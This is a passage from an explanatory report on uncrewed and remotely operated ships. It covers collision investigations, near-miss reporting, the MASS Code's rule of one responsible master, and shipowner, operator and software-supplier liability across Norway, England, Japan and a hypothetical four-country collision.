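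The recording was off, so investigators had no video from the craft with which to check whether a pilot with the cameras on would have seen the boat coming. At 20 knots, the boat covered its last nautical mile in three minutes, which might have been enough time to react. But a camera so close to the water might have shown mostly waves.

Two days after the collision, the Coast Guard was asking for basic details of the craft's operations, lighting and collision-avoidance system (NOAA, 2024). The NTSB published its findings on 27 October 2026, more than 26 months after the accident.

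The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the Coast Guard to set national safety standards for uncrewed vessels and put them into federal regulations. It asked NOAA to make its craft visible enough for the waters they work in, test whether other boaters can detect them, and match its remote monitoring to each craft's autonomy, mode and location. It asked the manufacturer to make the SP-48 easier to see. These are sensible responses to the collision, but none deals with recording, so an operator could follow all of them and still leave investigators without video next time.

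The Coast Guard may be slow to act. According to Swanson, it drafted a best-practice circular for such vessels in September 2020 but had not published it when the NTSB issued its report.

### The wind farm collision

In the second case, the crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* hit *X18*, an uncrewed survey craft 4.58 metres long, at 12:13 on 19 September 2025 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, in the North Sea off eastern England. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) describes clear weather, a low sun and a half-metre swell. The six people on *Iceni Legend* were unhurt, and the vessel returned to port with a damaged bow that was letting in water. *X18* sank, and its wreck is still on the seabed.

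Any data that *X18* stored only on board was probably lost when it sank, so the files that had already reached the shore matter a great deal. The interim report does not identify those files or describe what the remote operator or the transfer vessel's crew saw. MAIB looked at whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other, and its full report should cover this. In September 2026, a year after the collision, the investigation was complete but the report was still in draft. Stakeholders were to have 30 days to comment on it before publication.

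The MASS Code does not cover either craft, so its logging rules would not automatically apply to them. These two accidents are a good reason for governments to extend the rules to small survey craft.

### Safety claims with few public accidents

Detailed public reports on accidents involving remotely operated cargo ships are hard to find. This could mean that the ships are safe, that there are few of them, or that companies and authorities have not published the details. MAIB received reports of 1,631 accidents of all kinds in 2024, according to Out-Law News' *MAIB report flags concerns over ‘human watchkeepers’ in maritime industry*. The total alone doesn't show whether uncrewed vessels are safer than others, because that also depends on how many of the accidents involved uncrewed vessels and how many hours those vessels spent at sea.

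Even an accurate record of no accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A ship with a collision risk of 3 in 1,000 per crossing would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 crossings without a collision, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Completing them therefore gives reasonable confidence only that the risk is below about 3 in 1,000, which would be terrible for a ferry. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 crossings without a collision, or 82 years at ten crossings a day.

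Several ships could share the work, but only if they ran the same software in similar waters. The existing cargo ships still have navigators aboard, so their clean records don't show how the ships would perform without navigators.

A company that wants to support a safety claim should therefore publish figures on events that happen more often than collisions. It could give the number of lost links, fallback states and takeovers per thousand hours, and state how many people were on board. A port could then see whether these figures were improving, although they would not measure collision risk directly.

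### Reporting near misses

Near misses are also more frequent than collisions, but someone has to report them. Britain's Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) takes reports in confidence and publishes them with comments. CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV)* describes an uncrewed craft and its support vessel leaving a fuelling jetty just as many sailing boats entered the harbour. Neither vessel had room to manoeuvre safely.

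Confidential reporting can bring out facts that a company would rather not publish and that few employees would volunteer under their own names. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes a survey craft that capsized in busy waters on its way home. Commercial pressure had kept it at sea beyond its planned limits, although the marine team was worried about the weather.

The drawback is that readers can't count or check the cases. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes an accident much like the loss of *X18*. A crew transfer vessel heading into sun glare near a wind farm hit a low uncrewed craft, which sank immediately. This may be the same accident, but CHIRP does not name the vessels, so anyone adding up the public cases could count it twice.

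That report also shows how incomplete an account from one side can be. In its comments, CHIRP concentrates on the transfer vessel's crew and questions whether they were watching radar and AIS properly, but does not discuss what the remote operator saw or did. CHIRP does ask regulators to collect and share safety data from incidents, and to consider mandatory tracking or notification for uncrewed craft.

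Singapore launched its own confidential scheme for reporting near misses "in the maritime industry" in August 2026, according to CNA. That wording clearly covers pilots and ships' officers, but it may not cover kayakers. Singapore announced its trial with Ocean Infinity at the same safety week, so the scheme could gather evidence about remotely operated vessels from an early stage. How useful the scheme is to other harbour users will depend on whether they can submit reports and read the results.

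Reports from outsiders matter because a centre's staff may not know that a near miss has happened. In the earlier examples, only the kayaker and the fisherman in the fjord knew that anything had gone wrong. For the kayak, the centre's log would show that the operator took over and the ship passed about 120 metres away, which looks like a success. For the fjord, it would show that a sensor recovered and the ship resumed its voyage.

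Some outsiders will exaggerate, and opponents of a project might send dozens of complaints. The people running a scheme can check complaints by asking for the time and position of each event and comparing them with the ship's log. But they have to do this before the company deletes the log, which is another reason to keep data for longer than 30 days.

The Code's experience-building phase could collect such reports from around the world, but until IMO settles the template, it is unclear which events it will cover or who will be able to read about them. Governments and companies are to supply the reports, so a fisherman's account will be included only if one of them passes it on. Findings from formal investigations have another route, because IMO's safety committee approved a circular in May on how to analyse casualty reports and data-based studies, but that route is not open to near misses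 that nobody investigates.

A useful template would include the hours sailed in each mode, the number of ships per operator, and every lost link, fallback state and takeover. It would also include who reported each near miss, so that analysts could see whether outsiders were reporting events the centres had missed. IMO already lets registered members of the public read part of its ship casualty database. If it did the same with these records, removing company names where necessary, a harbour master deciding whether to accept a new ship's first visit could check how often similar ships had stopped unexpectedly.

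## Assigning responsibility for harm

Good records may show how an accident happened, but they don't settle who is liable, meaning who owes compensation or can be convicted. IMO's MASS Code leaves liability to other law, according to Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping*. The Code deals with operational responsibility, meaning who has to make sure the ship sails safely. Liability comes from treaties and national laws that mostly assume a crew on board.

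Although the Code is voluntary, it may influence court cases. UiT's article on the Code notes that practice under it may shape what authorities and companies treat as reasonable. A judge deciding whether a centre was careless could then compare its conduct with the Code.

### What each party controls and knows

| Party | What it controls | What it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Master | The ship, including the power to override its software | What the screens show, but often not why the software chose a manoeuvre |
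| Remote operator | The functions assigned to her during her watch | What her own screens show |
| Shipping company | Maintenance, routes and the choice of centre | The ship's history and the risk assessment |
| Company running the centre | Training, rosters, equipment ashore and the number of ships per operator | Workload and link quality across all its ships |
| Software supplier | Design, testing and updates | Known faults, including those that other customers have reported |
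| Classification society | The inspections it carries out | What the company submits and what its surveyors find |
| Flag State | Approval, and the power to withdraw it | The approval documents, but not what is happening at sea |

The person who can prevent an accident often lacks relevant information that others have. If the ship's software mistakes a marker buoy for a wave, the supplier may have heard of the same error from another customer, and the centre's managers may know that the operator has three ships to watch. The master, who is the only person able to stop the ship in the next minute, may know neither.

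### One master at a time

Under the MASS Code, one human master at a time is responsible for the ship, even while software is steering. The navigation system should not use a voyage plan until the master has approved it, and the shipping company should preserve the master's "overriding authority", which at sea traditionally means that a master may put safety before the company's orders. A remote master could therefore refuse to start a voyage because the link was poor or because she already had too much to do.

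The main argument for the rule is that someone can always be named as responsible. A coastguard that needs a decision has a person to ask, and two centres can't each assume that the other was in charge. The rule also keeps autonomous ships within existing law, because UNCLOS, the law of the sea convention that contains the duty to rescue, requires flag States to ensure that a qualified master is in charge of every ship.

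The master in command when an accident happens may not have caused it. Suppose one master approves a route through a crowded fishing ground and hands over command at 14:00, and the ship hits a boat at 14:03. The incoming master was responsible for the ship under the Code, but a court could still find the outgoing master negligent for approving the route, or the company negligent for allowing a handover there.

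An IMO working group supported in principle letting one person be master of several crewless ships at once, but postponed deciding the conditions. In March 2025, a draft German submission proposed considering the matter during the Code's experience-building phase, according to the Council of the EU's *Preparation of IMO/MSC 110* (2025). If governments allow the arrangement, a master could be responsible for two emergencies at the same time.

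### When the master could not have prevented the accident

Critics of the rule worry that it will put the blame on someone who could not understand the system or stop it in time. The UiT article calls this a "capability gap": the master has the responsibility without the information, time or authority to carry it out. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

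One precedent comes from land, where a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators faulted both the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and the company's safety culture. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The case shows that the person closest to an accident can end up as the only defendant, though it doesn't show that courts punish blameless operators, since this driver had been inattentive.

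Defenders of the rule can reply that the MASS Code also calls for means to intervene, auditable software and traceable developers. How much these measures would protect a master depends on the accident. Suppose a ship is travelling at 12 knots and its software does not detect a fishing boat until 40 seconds before impact. The ship covers about 250 metres in that time.

The override should work immediately, but 40 seconds is far less than the roughly three minutes that captains in the takeover survey said they needed to get ready. The Code provides for operators to have "ample time", so the master could argue that the company had failed her. But a prosecutor could cite paragraph 8.7.2 against her, which calls for remote operators to "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without risk to the task. The Code doesn't specify which provision prevails when the software warns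 too late.

An audit could later show that the software had detected the boat and rejected the detection. That finding might clear the master, but it would have come too late to help her during the 40 seconds. Tracing the software to its developer would give investigators a company to question, but would not make that company liable.

The reply is therefore only partly convincing. These safeguards help a master defend herself if she can get the records, and they give companies a reason to design better systems, but they do not make every accident preventable. It makes sense to have a named master who can give orders and answer questions, but being named should not count as proof of fault. The UiT article suggests examining instead whether the master had understandable information, enough time, clear authority and records that show what happened.

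### When a separate company runs the centre

A shipping company may run its own centre or hire another company to run one. Massterly already does this work for ships that serve other businesses. Under the MASS Code, a "remote operation management company" may have its own safety management system and certificates if the flag State agrees. Its system should supplement the shipping company's, and the centre's certificate should explain how the two systems work together.

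In England, whom an injured fisherman can sue could depend on who employs the ship's remote operator. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's 2021 legal study, written by lawyers at Swansea University, explains that a shipowner is liable for the negligence of its employees but normally not for that of independent contractors. The owner would therefore be liable if a sailor on the bridge failed to keep a look-out, but might not be if an operator at a centre run by a contractor made the same mistake. The Swansea lawyers called this "an indefensible anomaly" and recommended making owners liable for the centre's negligence.

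The fisherman could still sue the centre, which owes a duty of care to other vessels while it controls the ship. It probably also has a duty to monitor a ship that is steering itself and retake control in an emergency. But the centre may have few assets, so it might be unable to pay damages. British law requires the owners of ships of 300 gross tonnage or more to insure against claims like his, but that requirement does not clearly extend to an independent centre.

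A cargo owner may be better protected against a remote operations centre's mistakes than the owner of a fishing boat. Under the usual rules for carrying goods, the carrier must take proper care to make the ship seaworthy, and can't escape this duty by hiring a contractor. The carrier is therefore liable if a centre it hired plans a dangerous route before departure and the cargo is ruined. If the same bad planning leads to a collision with a fishing boat, the boat's owner may have a claim only against the centre.

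Norway's Maritime Code of 1994 has a wider rule, which makes a shipowner liable for faults by the master, crew, pilots, tugs and others who work in the service of the ship. An independent centre that steers the ship almost certainly falls into the last group, so the Norwegian rule largely avoids the problem in English law.

Japan's Commercial Code makes the shipowner liable for negligence by the master and other crew. Japanese law defines seafarers as people who work on board, so lawyers could dispute whether a remote operator counts. If the owner employs the operator directly, the owner would probably be liable anyway under the ordinary rules on employers' liability.

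| | Norway | England | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the owner liable for an independent centre's negligence? | Almost certainly | Normally not | Unclear |
| Is the owner liable for operators it employs? | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| How does the government approve remote operation? | Step by step, for particular ships and numbers of ships per operator | Under a code for workboats below 24 metres; case by case for larger ships | By inspecting and certifying each ship |

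These approvals, like the MASS Code's certificates for centres, concern particular ships and are not general licences to run a centre. A government that does not apply the Code may approve a centre only as part of the arrangements for a ship.

In Singapore, where OMS has its centre, collision liability still depends on fault and on the conduct expected of a prudent mariner, according to the website Legal Wires. Judges there will have to decide how a prudent mariner would act as a remote operator, with a two-second delay and no direct view from the ship.

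### A collision involving four countries

Suppose a cargo ship registered in Norway is heading for Plymouth with nobody aboard. An independent company in Indonesia operates it, using collision-avoidance software from a Japanese supplier. Five nautical miles off the English coast, the ship hits a fishing boat. The boat sinks, and its skipper survives with a broken leg.

Norway, as the flag State, must exercise effective control over the ship. It can certify the Indonesian centre or withdraw the certificate, but its inspectors can't enter the building without Indonesia's consent. British inspectors can examine the ship when it reaches Plymouth, but not the centre. *Act now, not later*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, warns that a ship certified by its flag State may still break a port's national rules. Indonesia has power over people and buildings on its territory, but the MASS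 Code gives it no role in approving the centre.

Even stopping the ship could be difficult. Stępień and Rivera León (2025), in *Law Enforcement in Autonomous Shipping*, argue that maritime law enforcement has always assumed that somebody is on board to obey an order. British officers would have to ask the remote operations centre to stop the ship, or risk damaging it by boarding. Stępień and Rivera León suggest basing jurisdiction on the centre's location, or agreeing by treaty to treat its staff as if they were in the coastal State's waters. They concede that enforcing the law against people in a distant country would often still be impossible in practice.

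Basing jurisdiction on the centre's location would give the main role to a government that can send inspectors there. But companies might move their centres to whichever country had the weakest rules, as some shipowners already do when registering ships. A more modest option would be an agreement between the flag State and the State where the centre is located, which could cover inspections and access to records. Iva Parlov explores such agreements in the Journal of International Maritime Law.

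The skipper's lawyers would want an English court to arrest the ship, which means holding it until the owner provides security, such as an insurer's guarantee. UNCLOS limits the arrest of passing ships over civil claims, but allows it for liabilities that a ship incurs during its voyage through the coastal State's waters, which include liability for this collision.

The English statute allows claimants to arrest a ship for "damage done by a ship", which the courts have understood as damage caused by the negligence of those in possession of the ship or their employees. The Swansea lawyers found it unclear whether this covers negligence by an outside operations centre. In some cases, claimants may arrest another ship with the same owner, but they can't arrest a ship just because the same centre operates it.

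Britain may prosecute crimes in its territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. UNCLOS restricts arrests on board passing foreign ships, but allows them if the consequences of the crime extend to the coastal State. In this case, the person the police want to question is in Indonesia, so they would need Indonesian help or extradition.

They would also need a suitable offence. The main British offence of endangering other ships applies only to masters and seamen who are on board or in the "immediate vicinity", so it would not cover an operator at a desk in Indonesia. A related offence of neglecting one's duty has no such limit. The Swansea lawyers thought it would probably cover a remote master but might not cover her subordinates.

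If the collision had happened 20 miles offshore, UNCLOS would have allowed only the flag State or the accused person's own country to prosecute anyone in the service of the ship. Only Norway or the Philippines could then have prosecuted a Filipino master working in Indonesia. Indonesia could argue that the rule was not meant to stop it from prosecuting someone for what she did in an office on its territory.

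In a civil case, an English court would normally apply English law because the damage happened in English waters. The skipper would have a good claim against the centre if he could prove negligence. He would have a claim against the Norwegian owner only if the owner itself had been at fault, for example by hiring an incompetent centre or failing to maintain the sensors. If the damage had happened in a Norwegian fjord, the owner would almost certainly have been liable for the centre's mistake too.

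If the skipper won in England but the centre had assets only in Indonesia, the skipper might have to sue it again there, because Indonesian courts generally do not enforce foreign judgments.

He could also consider suing the classification society. In 1995, Britain's highest court held that a society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost after its surveyor let a damaged ship continue its voyage. That decision concerned property, so it doesn't rule out a claim for injury. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that certifying a ship on a State's behalf does not automatically entitle a society to the State's immunity. Norway itself would probably claim immunity in an English court, though Britain could complain that Norway had neglected its duties under UNCLOS.

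**Product liability.** The Japanese supplier is liable under English law if it wrote the software negligently and this caused the damage. Proving negligence would require access to its code and test results. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 removes the need to prove negligence, but it covers physical products and not software alone. If the software came built into a navigation unit, the skipper could argue that the unit was defective. The Act would cover the injury to his leg but not the damage to his boat, because it excludes commercial property. The Swansea lawyers were also unsure how far out to sea the Act applies.

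A directive the EU adopted in 2024 will change its product liability rules to count software as a product in its own right. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so they won't help people harmed by most software now at sea. They also exclude damage to property used only for work, such as a fishing boat.

An international convention lets shipowners cap their total liability for an accident according to the size of the ship. The cap is set in the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth somewhat more than a euro. For a ship of 3,000 gross tonnage, the limit is about 2.1 million units for property and another 4.2 million for deaths and injuries. Claims from a collision with one small fishing boat would probably not reach these limits, but claims from a collision with a ferry carrying many passengers could.

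An owner loses the cap on its liability only if it personally caused the loss, either on purpose or recklessly and knowing that such a loss would probably result. A group of Swansea lawyers considered this almost impossible to prove after a software error. Even failing to install updates would usually not count as reckless.

Whether the centre can also use the cap is disputed. The convention covers a ship's "operator", and the Swansea lawyers argued that this should include a remote centre. In December 2021, however, the English Court of Appeal read the word narrowly in a case about a barge that had damaged a power cable off Dover. It held that operating a vessel's machinery was not enough to make a company its operator. A centre that also manages the voyage has a better argument but could still lose. Vio and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska (2024) examine the same problem, including whether a remote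 operator is the owner's servant or an independent contractor. Software suppliers can't use the cap, so a supplier could owe more than the shipowner.

| Issue | Mostly settled | Disputed or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Norway certifies the centre; Britain may inspect the ship in port | How Norway can inspect a centre in Indonesia without a standing agreement |
| Arrest | UNCLOS allows it for this collision | Whether English law allows it if only the outside centre was at fault |
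| Criminal charges | Britain may prosecute crimes in its territorial sea | Which offences cover a master or operator abroad |
| Civil claims | The centre is liable for its own negligence | Whether English law should also make the owner liable |
| Product liability | A negligent supplier can be liable | How far Britain's no-fault rules apply to software and accidents at sea |
| Limits | The owner can use the cap; the software supplier can't | Whether the centre can use it |

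If the ship had been an oil tanker that spilled its cargo, a separate treaty would have made the owner liable without proof of fault. It is still unclear whether victims could also sue the remote operator for negligence, according to Koç University's *When an Autonomous Ship Spills Oil, Who Is Legally Protected?* (2026).

### Proving fault without the data

The skipper's claim against the centre depends on records that are mostly in Indonesia. In a collision case, the person claiming compensation normally has to prove fault. A 1910 convention, which applies in Britain, Norway and many other countries, abolished legal presumptions of fault after collisions. The United States never joined it. If a ship broke a safety rule meant to prevent collisions, American courts presume that the ship helped cause the accident unless its owner proves otherwise.

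If a moving ship hits a stationary fishing boat in clear daylight, an English judge may infer that somebody was negligent without knowing exactly what went wrong. On an ordinary ship, that is often enough to hold the owner liable, because the owner is responsible for whichever crew member made the mistake. With an autonomous ship, the mistake could have been the remote operations centre's, the supplier's or the owner's, so the judge might infer negligence without being able to tell which company should pay.

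The case of the *Happy Aras*, an ordinary cargo ship, shows how much depends on the burden of proof. The ship ran aground in Turkey, and its owner wanted the cargo's insurer to contribute to the cost of saving ship and cargo. Hill Dickinson's *HAPPY ARAS* reports that the ship had no voyage data recorder and did not need one, and that nobody had plotted its position during the hour before the grounding. The crew gave no evidence beyond brief statements to a Turkish court, so the ship's track had to be reconstructed from AIS data.

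The shipowner lost *Unity Ship Group S.A. v Euroins Insurance JSC* in the Admiralty Court in January 2026. The court found that the master was incompetent and that this had caused the grounding. The insurer Steamship Mutual explains that the owner then had to prove it had taken proper care in appointing him. The owner called no evidence from the crew, which counted against it.

In the collision off Plymouth, the skipper has to prove that the centre was negligent, so the centre would benefit from staying silent. He could tell from AIS data that the ship never turned, but not whether anyone ashore was watching.

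Missing logs can affect who is held responsible, depending on why they are missing. In a case from the First World War, the commander of a German hospital ship had destroyed papers before the British captured it. The court held that deliberately destroying a document creates a strong presumption that it would have hurt the case of whoever destroyed it. A party that lost a document innocently only has to do without it as evidence. In American federal courts, a judge may tell a jury to assume that lost electronic data was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it.

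A centre that deletes its logs after 30 days under a routine policy would therefore probably avoid the harshest inference. If it deletes them after the skipper has asked in writing for them to be kept, a judge has much more reason to infer that they would have hurt the centre's case. Even then, the skipper needs other evidence that the centre was at fault, because a missing log can strengthen a weak case but can't prove fault by itself.

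Under the EU's new product liability rules, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise. The rules apply only to claims over defective products, so a skipper who blames a remote operator's poor look-out can't rely on them, even if the centre holds the only recording of what was on the operator's screen.
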